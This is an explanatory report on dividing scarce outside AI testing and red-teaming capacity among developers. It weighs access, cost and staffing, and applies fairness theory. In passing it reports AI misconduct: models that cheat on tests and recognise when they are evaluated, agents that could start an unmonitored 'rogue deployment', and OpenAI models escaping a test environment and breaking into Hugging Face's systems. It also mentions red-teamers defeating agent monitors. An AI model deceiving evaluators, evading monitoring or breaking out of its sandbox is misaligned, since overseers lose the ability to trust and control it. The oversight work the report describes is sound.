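# How to allocate scarce external evaluation and red-teaming capacity across AI developers

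## Outside testing of AI models and why it is scarce

In an external evaluation, people who do not work for an artificial intelligence (AI) company test its model, a system that uses the model, or the company itself. They usually test large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Even the developers of these models learn what they can do and where they fail mostly by trying them out. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but outsiders bring specialist knowledge that a developer may lack, and they have no product to launch. Few people can do this work well, and they cannot serve every developer that could use them. Someone therefore has to decide whose models get outside testing and how thorough it is, or leave this to custom and chance.

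These outsiders would still be needed if AI companies published more information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what matters about the safety of a leading model is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. It adds that the record of other industries gives the public good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. The paper covers "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence.

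### What outside evaluators do

In most evaluations, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, especially in fields where skill is dangerous. If a model proves good at hacking or biology, its developer can make it refuse such work for the general public. Other evaluations test for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or acting outside the assigned task.

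The best-known capability evaluation comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR estimates that GPT-4 (March 2023) could manage programming tasks that take people about four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) could manage tasks that take about twelve hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

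Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They often target safeguards, which are meant to keep a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. Red-teamers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, search for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later generation, according to a December 2025 release from AISI's parent department, DSIT, titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

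Other red-teamers attack the controls that companies place on their own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026, both of which exposed new vulnerabilities. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with the loss of human control over AI, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent.

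Outsiders also review evidence that a developer has gathered. Anthropic writes reports on the risks its models pose, and METR has published reviews of particular sections, such as those on the risks of automating AI research. These reviewers run few or no new tests and judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a writer from Redwood Research who posts as Buck separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different. If that is right, fewer evaluators are available for each kind of work than a headcount would suggest, because someone who is good at reviewing risk reports cannot simply replace a specialist in biology or hacking.

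For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it concluded that agents working inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

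The word "audit" is broader than any of these. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Such an audit covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It examines the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company before it reaches any customer. Audits differ in assurance level, meaning how much confidence their findings justify. Brundage and colleagues define four levels and consider the top two not yet feasible.

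### Who does the work

METR is the most prominent of the nonprofits. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it acknowledges that it relies heavily on free computing from them. It had about 30 people in the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and about 35 by August. In late November its website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting leadership and policy. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology. Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems, and Apollo Research tests, among other things, whether models scheme against their users.

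Commercial firms also do some of the testing. EquiStamp's business is third-party evaluation. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's.

Two government offices matter most for outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and reports having more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026 but is still better known as CAISI.

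Press reports disagree about how far the American office, CAISI, lags behind the British one, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both funding ratios appear to be right, but they use different budget figures. A DSIT table shows £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. These are about $89 million and $81 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million. CAISI's regular allocation is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of $81 million. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan that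 CAISI is drawing over two years, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million, or just over a sixth of $89 million. Because the loan ends, one-eighth is the better guide to what CAISI can plan on.

The gap may well widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million in October 2026, while the bill in Congress that Transformer thought most relevant would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million. The difference already shows in published results. The documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence of what CAISI's staff can do, because in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments, and CAISI may have shared findings privately.

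METR and AISI together thus have more than 125 technical staff, some of whom do research rather than test any particular developer's model. Even with a generous allowance for CAISI and the smaller organisations, the total is only in the hundreds.

### What a test uses up

An evaluation needs more than people, and a shortage of anything else it needs can also stop it. Testers complain most about having too little time with the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers had only days to study a new model before its release, when they had once had weeks. These testers often had to share a single API endpoint, the connection that outside programs use to send requests to a model, and the developer capped the rate of requests. They soon hit the cap and could not run a large or thorough evaluation in the days they had, and extra staff would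 not have helped much.

SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its assessment, but received four days, NPR reported. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio received. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. These figures all come from testers, who naturally want longer access, but SecureBio published its own in a disclosure that OpenAI could correct.

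Access can also depend on governments, and without it evaluators cannot test a model, however much money or however many specialists they have. In the autumn of 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had stated that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The British AI minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

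Computing power is easier to buy, but the bill has grown as testing has moved from fixed lists of questions to agents. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains why. On the older question-based benchmarks, differences between models tend to show up in a small share of the questions. Researchers found that they could cut the computing for one of these benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The shortcut available for agent tests cuts computing by a factor of only two to three and a half, because each item is a long chain of steps whose outcome varies from one attempt to the next.

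The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Running each combination eight times, enough to give some indication of reliability, would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because, on one well-known test, performance can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight. METR's own experiments can be even more expensive. In a study of whether models could speed up the training of a small language model, it allowed up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs for each run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR has donated computing, but many university groups do not, and they run out of money while they still have technical ideas to try.

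Anyone who handles an unreleased model must also be able to keep it secret. METR (2026) describes strict identity controls, isolated networks, barriers that keep sensitive information from staff who do not need it, and constant monitoring for signs of attack. It strengthened these measures after two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A new evaluation group would need comparable defences before a developer could prudently give it access to an unreleased model. If a test involves classified knowledge, for example about weapons, the testers may also need security clearance, which only a government can grant.

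Test material also becomes less useful over time, because a model that has met a question in its training data may recall the answer, and its score then reveals little about its ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examined the 46 groups of tasks behind METR's well-known chart and could identify 35 of them in METR's public code. Eleven of these contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public but whose solutions were not. An outsider therefore cannot easily rule out that a model had memorised them, though this does not prove that any had.

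Tests also become less useful as models improve. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. METR has since added much longer tasks. Replacement tests can be expensive, and in security work they are also sensitive. Chris Canal, the head of EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, which would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal said the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. The information loses most of its value once the flaw becomes public.

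### Why money alone does not end the shortage

METR is the best test of whether funding would solve the shortage of outside testing, because it already has the funding. Yet in August 2026 it had about 35 employees, perhaps five more than in the spring. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that month that METR was short of talent, not money, though its job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year. Business Standard, which relayed the interview, added that METR had since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. That would pay about 140 people the top advertised salary for a year, four times METR's entire staff. Much of the money will go to other things, but METR could clearly pay more people than it employs.

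金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarizes the interview more fully, in Chinese. Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger, and said METR could already raise the money to do so. Government agencies, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help understanding what AI can do, and METR had far more work than its staff could cover.

METR might fill a post that stays empty at $503,000 by offering a million. But the new recruit would probably come from another evaluator, which would only move the shortage, or from an AI developer, which has more money to spend. Experts have strong reasons to move the other way, to AI developers. Hashim's June 2026 newsletter, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described AI companies hiring one outside expert after another. The median American professor in philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000,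 and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim suspected that access tempted people even more than pay, since only insiders can see the most advanced systems. The examples were economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser rather than testers, but testers have at least as much reason to want to see the models up close.

Automation offers limited relief from the shortage of outside testers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, even as models kept improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check. Models may well take over more of the routine work, such as running existing tests and reading the logs, but a small number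 of people still decide what to test and what would count as an answer.

More money would clearly help CAISI, by contrast, but it also has other problems. The government appointed a director in April 2026 and removed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, other staff have left, and the acting director also runs CAISI's parent institute. Transformer also noted that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government had any legal duty to heed CAISI's findings.

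### Rising demand

Meanwhile, the work for outside evaluators is growing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluation for large developers. Developers also release strong models in quick succession. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months after GPT-5.2, the previous leader on METR's chart, and its estimated task length was twice as long.

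Each model also takes longer to examine. Better safeguards take longer to break, so AISI's red-teamers went from needing minutes to needing hours, and longer test tasks take more time to set and mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models had started to cheat more in tests and to recognise when someone was testing them. Evaluators then have to work out how the model would behave unobserved, which they can't do from a score alone.

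Several people in the field also think that one test per model is not enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals could cause harm during training or internal testing, so testing it just before release is too late. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system around the model. They want new reviews after every major change and continuous automated monitoring. If developers accepted both arguments, the same few hundred people would have to examine each model many times.

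In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish what it finds, with a few narrow exceptions. No earlier oversight of a single company has gone this far. But METR's website lists only 25 technical staff, and extending the arrangement to OpenAI, Google and Meta would occupy 24 of them. The six are at Anthropic because it offered access and METR accepted. A different rule might send some of them to the developer whose models could do the most damage, or to one that no outsider has examined.

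## What is being divided and who has a claim to it

Anyone who wants a different rule has to say whether it should divide evaluators' time, assurance, or safety. Time can be measured in tester-weeks, where one tester-week is a week of work by one qualified outside evaluator. It matters only for what it produces, which is grounds to believe or doubt what a developer says about its model. Auditors call this assurance, and it is useful mainly because someone may act on it and make the model safer. Developers differ in how much assurance a tester-week yields and in how much safety follows, so equal shares of time are usually unequal shares of assurance and of safety.

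### Time, assurance and safety

How much evaluators can accomplish in a given time depends largely on their access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists what a credible evaluation needs besides time and computing power. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they can examine its inner workings. They also need the freedom to choose their methods and present the results as they see fit. Developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, so the same number of weeks can be far less productive at one developer than at another.

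A week of testing also gives outsiders less reason for confidence when the tester's income depends on the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with EU law on general-purpose AI (GPAI), counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Assurance also goes out of date faster when companies update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk, which Brundage and colleagues describe as frequent.

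How much external testing improves safety depends on how dangerous the model was, how much the developer's own staff had already found, and whether anyone acts on the findings. A made-up example shows how far tester time, questions settled, and harm averted can diverge. Developers P and Q share six tester-weeks, and the testers have ten questions about each model. A tester-week settles two questions at P, which gives full access, and one at Q, which offers only a slow public connection. P's staff have already fixed most of what outsiders would find, so each settled question averts one unit of expected harm at P and four at Q.

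| What the allocator equalises | Weeks at P | Weeks at Q | Questions settled at P and Q | Harm averted at P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | 6 and 3 | 6 and 12 |
| Assurance | 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 16 |
| Safety gained | 4 | 2 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 8 |

Even "equal safety" can mean equal reductions in harm or equal remaining harm. Suppose outside testing could avert 10 units of harm at P and 40 at Q. If each developer gains 8, P has 2 left and Q has 32. An allocator who wanted the remaining harm to be as nearly equal as possible would send all six weeks to Q, leaving 10 at P and 16 at Q. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, proved that this conflict is general. An allocation can equalise both two groups' average gains over their worst outcome and their average shortfalls from their best only if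 the groups have the same amount to gain on average. In the records of a homelessness service, the actual allocation favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

Philosophers of distributive justice separate the question of what to distribute from the question of how to distribute it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) assumes, for simplicity, that a given amount of a resource is equally valuable to everyone. That assumption does not hold for outside testing, so a rule for dividing tester-weeks also needs an argument about what those weeks achieve.

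Assurance is a poor target in one respect, because a developer could attract attention, or exhaust the testers, by being obstructive. In the table, Q receives twice as many weeks as P because it gave worse access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose as a partial remedy that evaluators be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. Q would then get an unfavourable report instead of extra weeks. Safety is the reason for testing, but nobody can allocate it directly, so it is probably sensible to allocate time and judge the allocation by the safety that results.

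### Whom testing serves

A developer may want outside testing because testers can find faults that its staff missed, and their approval can reassure customers or open a market. The public wants protection from the developer's models. Testing serves both interests when the developer fixes what the testers find, but the interests conflict when the developer would prefer a quick and favourable report.

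Kalkar and colleagues warn against confusing the company under evaluation with the people whose decisions the evidence should support. In one survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know how a model behaves in their own work, which a test of the model alone may not show. For example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening would justify an independent evaluation.

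In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) had earlier named users, civil society and policymakers as the groups that need reliable information about large language models (LLMs). If testing serves these groups, counting developers is a poor way to estimate how many people benefit, because one developer may have a few hundred users and another may have hundreds of millions.

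### What it means to have a claim

The philosopher John Broome's paper "Fairness" (1990) offers a way to decide whether developers are themselves owed a share of this capacity. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, which Broome calls claims. Others are only reasons to do good.

Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, illustrates a mere reason with two strangers on a hike who both have headaches. You have one aspirin, and half would help neither of them. You have more reason to give it to the one with the worse headache, but you owe it to neither. Even a real need may not create a claim. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, imagines someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. They might have a claim on a neighbour they have helped before, but on very few other people.

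The distinction matters because Broome thinks an allocator can add up mere reasons and send the good wherever it helps most, whereas fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. Both debts are equally binding, so the fair course is to repay half of each, 10 and 30. On Broome's strictly comparative view, payments of 5 and 15 would be just as fair, though Romeo would have another moral reason to pay out the rest. Wintein and Heilmann think it is unfair in itself to leave a debt unpaid when Romeo has the money to pay more of it.

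An allocator who sends every tester to the most dangerous model wrongs the other developers if developers are like Abram and Benvolio, even if this averts the most harm, but wrongs none of them if they are like Jack and Jill.

### Whether a company has a claim

The best argument for a company's claim is that the law may require it to be evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. A company cannot obey such a law if no qualified auditor is available. A government that requires a driving test and decides who may give it arguably owes each learner an appointment. By the same reasoning, a government that requires companies to be tested in order to do business, and controls who may test them, owes each company a reasonable chance to comply.

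The size of such a claim would be the amount of work an adequate audit takes. Suppose one company needs twelve tester-weeks and another needs four, but only eight are available. Dividing the weeks in proportion to the companies' needs, as Romeo divides his money, gives them six and two, and neither finishes its audit. Proportional division works badly when half of a good is nearly worthless, and Broome recommended a lottery for some goods of this kind.

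Current law supports this argument only weakly. The Illinois statute requires competent and financially independent auditors but names no body to approve them, so the state does not control the supply. Under the European code, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories may go without outside evaluators if they cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. A shortage of testers therefore need not keep a company out of the market, and the public bears the risk instead. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would create a stronger claim, because it would require very large developers to undergo assessment twice a year by organisations that the Commerce Department has licensed.

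Another argument is fair competition. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems, and a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If the evaluators have time for one company but not for its equally willing rival, the rival can reasonably object to going without a legal advantage that the state created.

Piller observes that two competing firms might both prefer that neither receive a public resource, since each would rather forgo it than fall behind. Broome's theory gives this preference some support, because giving nothing to either firm is the only way to treat their equal claims equally. But if the resource is safety testing, the public would be left with two untested models. Broome accepted that other considerations can outweigh fairness, and they clearly would here.

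The case against a company's claim is that wanting or even needing a benefit does not oblige anyone to provide it. METR's donors pay it to study dangerous capabilities, and it has not undertaken to serve every developer that asks, so a company it turns down has little ground for complaint unless METR had promised to help. AISI spends public money and owes its work to the public. A company cannot complain if AISI tests a competitor's riskier model instead, though the company's customers might complain if AISI never tested its models. It would also be odd if a company could strengthen its own claim on scarce testers by building something more dangerous.

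Philosophers have questioned Broome's distinction, on which this case rests. Hooker cites William Godwin, who held that people have a right to whatever would do the most good in their possession. If Godwin was right, every reason to benefit someone could also be a duty owed to that person, and the distinction would be hard to draw. This would not help the companies much, because the people a test protects usually benefit most from it, so the right to it would mostly be theirs.

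Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, raises the problem that if fairness is only the proportional satisfaction of claims, it cannot guide the distribution of things that nobody is owed. Yet most people would call it unfair if a public office tested only companies with friends in government, even if it owed no company a test. Hooker's account allows for this complaint because it separates the content of a rule from its consistent and impartial application. A company can fairly demand that an allocator apply its rule impartially, whatever the rule is.

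Companies appear to have a limited claim. They can demand impartial treatment and that promises made to them be kept. Where the state requires testing and controls who does it, they can also demand a reasonable chance to comply. Developing AI does not by itself entitle them to a share of testers. The people a model puts at risk have a better claim, mainly against the developer that creates the risk and the government that is supposed to protect them. They may never have agreed to the risk, and most do not profit from it.

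### Three meanings of "worst off"

Many rules for allocating scarce goods favour the worst off. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to distinguish this principle from two others. An institution can help those who are worst off beforehand, as organ programmes do when they put the sickest patients first. It can choose those who will be best off afterwards, as some elite schools do. Or it can choose those who will gain most, as medics do in wartime triage when they pass over both those who will recover without treatment and those they cannot save.

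All three principles need a measure of how well off each candidate is. For outside testing, "worst off" could mean the developer with the least testing, the developer with the fewest resources, or the people most exposed to harm.

A rich laboratory with strong in-house testers could still be the least tested developer if only outside tests count, because it may never have admitted outside testers. Its models may reach hundreds of millions of people, and European Commission guidance in the code lists the number of users among the sources of risk. But its own staff may already have removed much of the danger. Outsiders would then partly be checking work its staff have done well, which is valuable for public trust but may prevent little further harm.

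A start-up with little money and no testers of its own might take an open model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and adapt it for biology. Outsiders may have examined the original model, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version should not automatically carry over to a modified one. The start-up is therefore probably worst off in both testing and resources. The risk of serious harm depends on what the adapted model does. A tool that sorts research papers may be harmless, while one that helps people design pathogens could endanger millions who have never heard of it, so the number of users is a poor measure of the risk in this case.

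A foreign developer that refuses access may be rich and yet have the least outside testing of all. By refusing, it gives up any claim it had to be tested, but its users don't give up theirs, and they may be the most exposed people of the three groups. Extra tester-weeks may still do little for them. If the model is open, evaluators can download it without permission. If it is closed, they can query the public version, although Adan and colleagues note that such access is insufficient for many rigorous audits. In that case, pressure from a government may protect users better than more testers would.

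Exposure can also vary among users of the same model. In a 2025 joint exercise between national AI institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself. If the institutes leading the tests overlook a language, its speakers may remain exposed even after many weeks of testing on a developer's models.

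Since the public has the stronger claim, "worst off" should ordinarily refer to the people most exposed to harm. A developer's lack of money or previous testing still matters as evidence about the risk. A company that cannot afford testers has probably missed more faults, and nobody can say with confidence how dangerous an untested model is.

### Five developers and six blocks

Allocation rules are easier to compare using a single example. Five imaginary developers, A to E, share six blocks of outside testing. Each block is four tester-weeks, so the total is 24 tester-weeks, or roughly one week's work for METR's 25 technical staff. A developer's preventable harm is the expected harm from its models that outside testing could still avert after the developer has done its own testing. The example's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

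| Developer | Description | Preventable harm | Left after one block | Left after two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large, strong in-house testing | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| B | Large, weaker in-house testing | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| C | Mid-sized, releases open models | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| D | Small, works on biology | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| E | Small, ordinary chatbot | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each block halves the preventable harm that remains, so a developer that starts with H and receives n blocks is left with H/2ⁿ. Returns diminish because testers tend to find the easier faults first. In this simplified example, all five developers give equally good access and act on what the testers find, so Q's slow connection and the foreign developer's refusal are left out.

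One block therefore removes the same proportion of preventable harm at every developer, which is half. In absolute terms, a first block averts 20 units of harm at B and only 1 at E. Mashiat and colleagues showed that when groups respond differently to the same help, comparing ratios generally leads to different conclusions about fairness than comparing differences. "Worst off" can also mean different things, since D and E are the smallest developers but B has the most preventable harm.

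The example also treats the amount of preventable harm as known before testing begins, whereas a real allocator would have to estimate it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest predicting a model's capabilities from earlier models, then increasing or reducing scrutiny as its true capabilities become clear. An allocator following that advice would need to hold back some blocks until the first results arrived.

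## Invitation, payment and waiting lists

Each developer decides whether to invite evaluators, hire them or go without, and no one allocates testing across the industry. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such invitations partly as a way to build trust in the company's own evaluations. Evaluators can also test a released model uninvited, with only a customer's access. Developers' choices therefore mostly determine how testing is now divided among them, and evaluators' publication lists show the result.

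### Whose models outsiders test

In November 2026 METR listed 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. Seven of those covered only OpenAI models, three only Anthropic models, and two covered both. For the other three reports, METR tested Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, without the companies' involvement. None of the 15 reports covered a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access and free usage.

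METR's assessments of whole companies cover more developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) included Google and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR also names Amazon among the partners in its pilots. But Anthropic has received most of the rest of this work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one comparable review for OpenAI, on the company's methods for testing its open models.

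Anthropic also invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks without payment, Scripps News reports. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Invited evaluators can evidently publish unwelcome findings, though Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

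Invitations still influence what evaluators write. METR let any company withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public notice before the company approved the use of its confidential information, so readers would not have known if one had withdrawn. METR also acknowledges that it relies on good working relationships with companies. It contested relatively few redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

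Apollo Research's record is even more concentrated. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Twelve concern OpenAI models, three Anthropic models and one a Meta model. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of one of the Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6. The list probably omits some work that no system card mentions, because Apollo says in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations for all major laboratories in 2025.

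Some concentration is reasonable because OpenAI and Anthropic have released many of the most capable models, and METR and Apollo both study dangers that grow with capability. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's models are similarly capable and appear in neither list.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. It finds that developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per system card. The same few evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is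 significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

The mapping shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. A count of evaluations gives a quick test the same weight as one that took weeks, so outsiders' share of the total work could be larger or smaller than 32 per cent. Developers that publish no system card do not appear, which probably excludes most small developers and makes outside testing look more common than it is.

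Developers' own testing is also uneven across subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 outside sources for evaluations of subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial. If developers also choose what outsiders may examine, they can easily leave the same gaps in outside testing.

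Governments have extended testing to some companies that the nonprofits' lists hardly cover. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These companies are still among the world's largest developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August to discuss the rules for frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept the result private.

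A smaller developer can turn to a commercial tester. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI announced in 2025 that "model builders of all sizes" would be able to use tests it was developing with CAISI's predecessor, and then choose whether to share the results with the government. This was a promise about a service Scale hoped to sell, and it does not show that small developers have bought any.

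### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have much the same access as employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Testers who reach a model only through an external connection learn little about how the company controls its own agents. Companies' control of their agents became a public concern in July, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

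OpenAI asked two METR employees and a third researcher to investigate that incident. They initially had two days on site, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the model involved. The researchers also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

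The White House accord of September 29 did little to settle who should test whom. CNBC (2026) describes it as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Companies still had to work out how evaluators would be funded and what they would be allowed to see.

Anthropic answered with three tiers of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR's six researchers are in the top tier, which adds access close to an employee's, but they cannot see customer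 data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

METR pays its own staff, while Anthropic pays directly for the evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. CNBC reports that Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The two also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. These terms come from the announcements, as quoted by the blogger thezvi.

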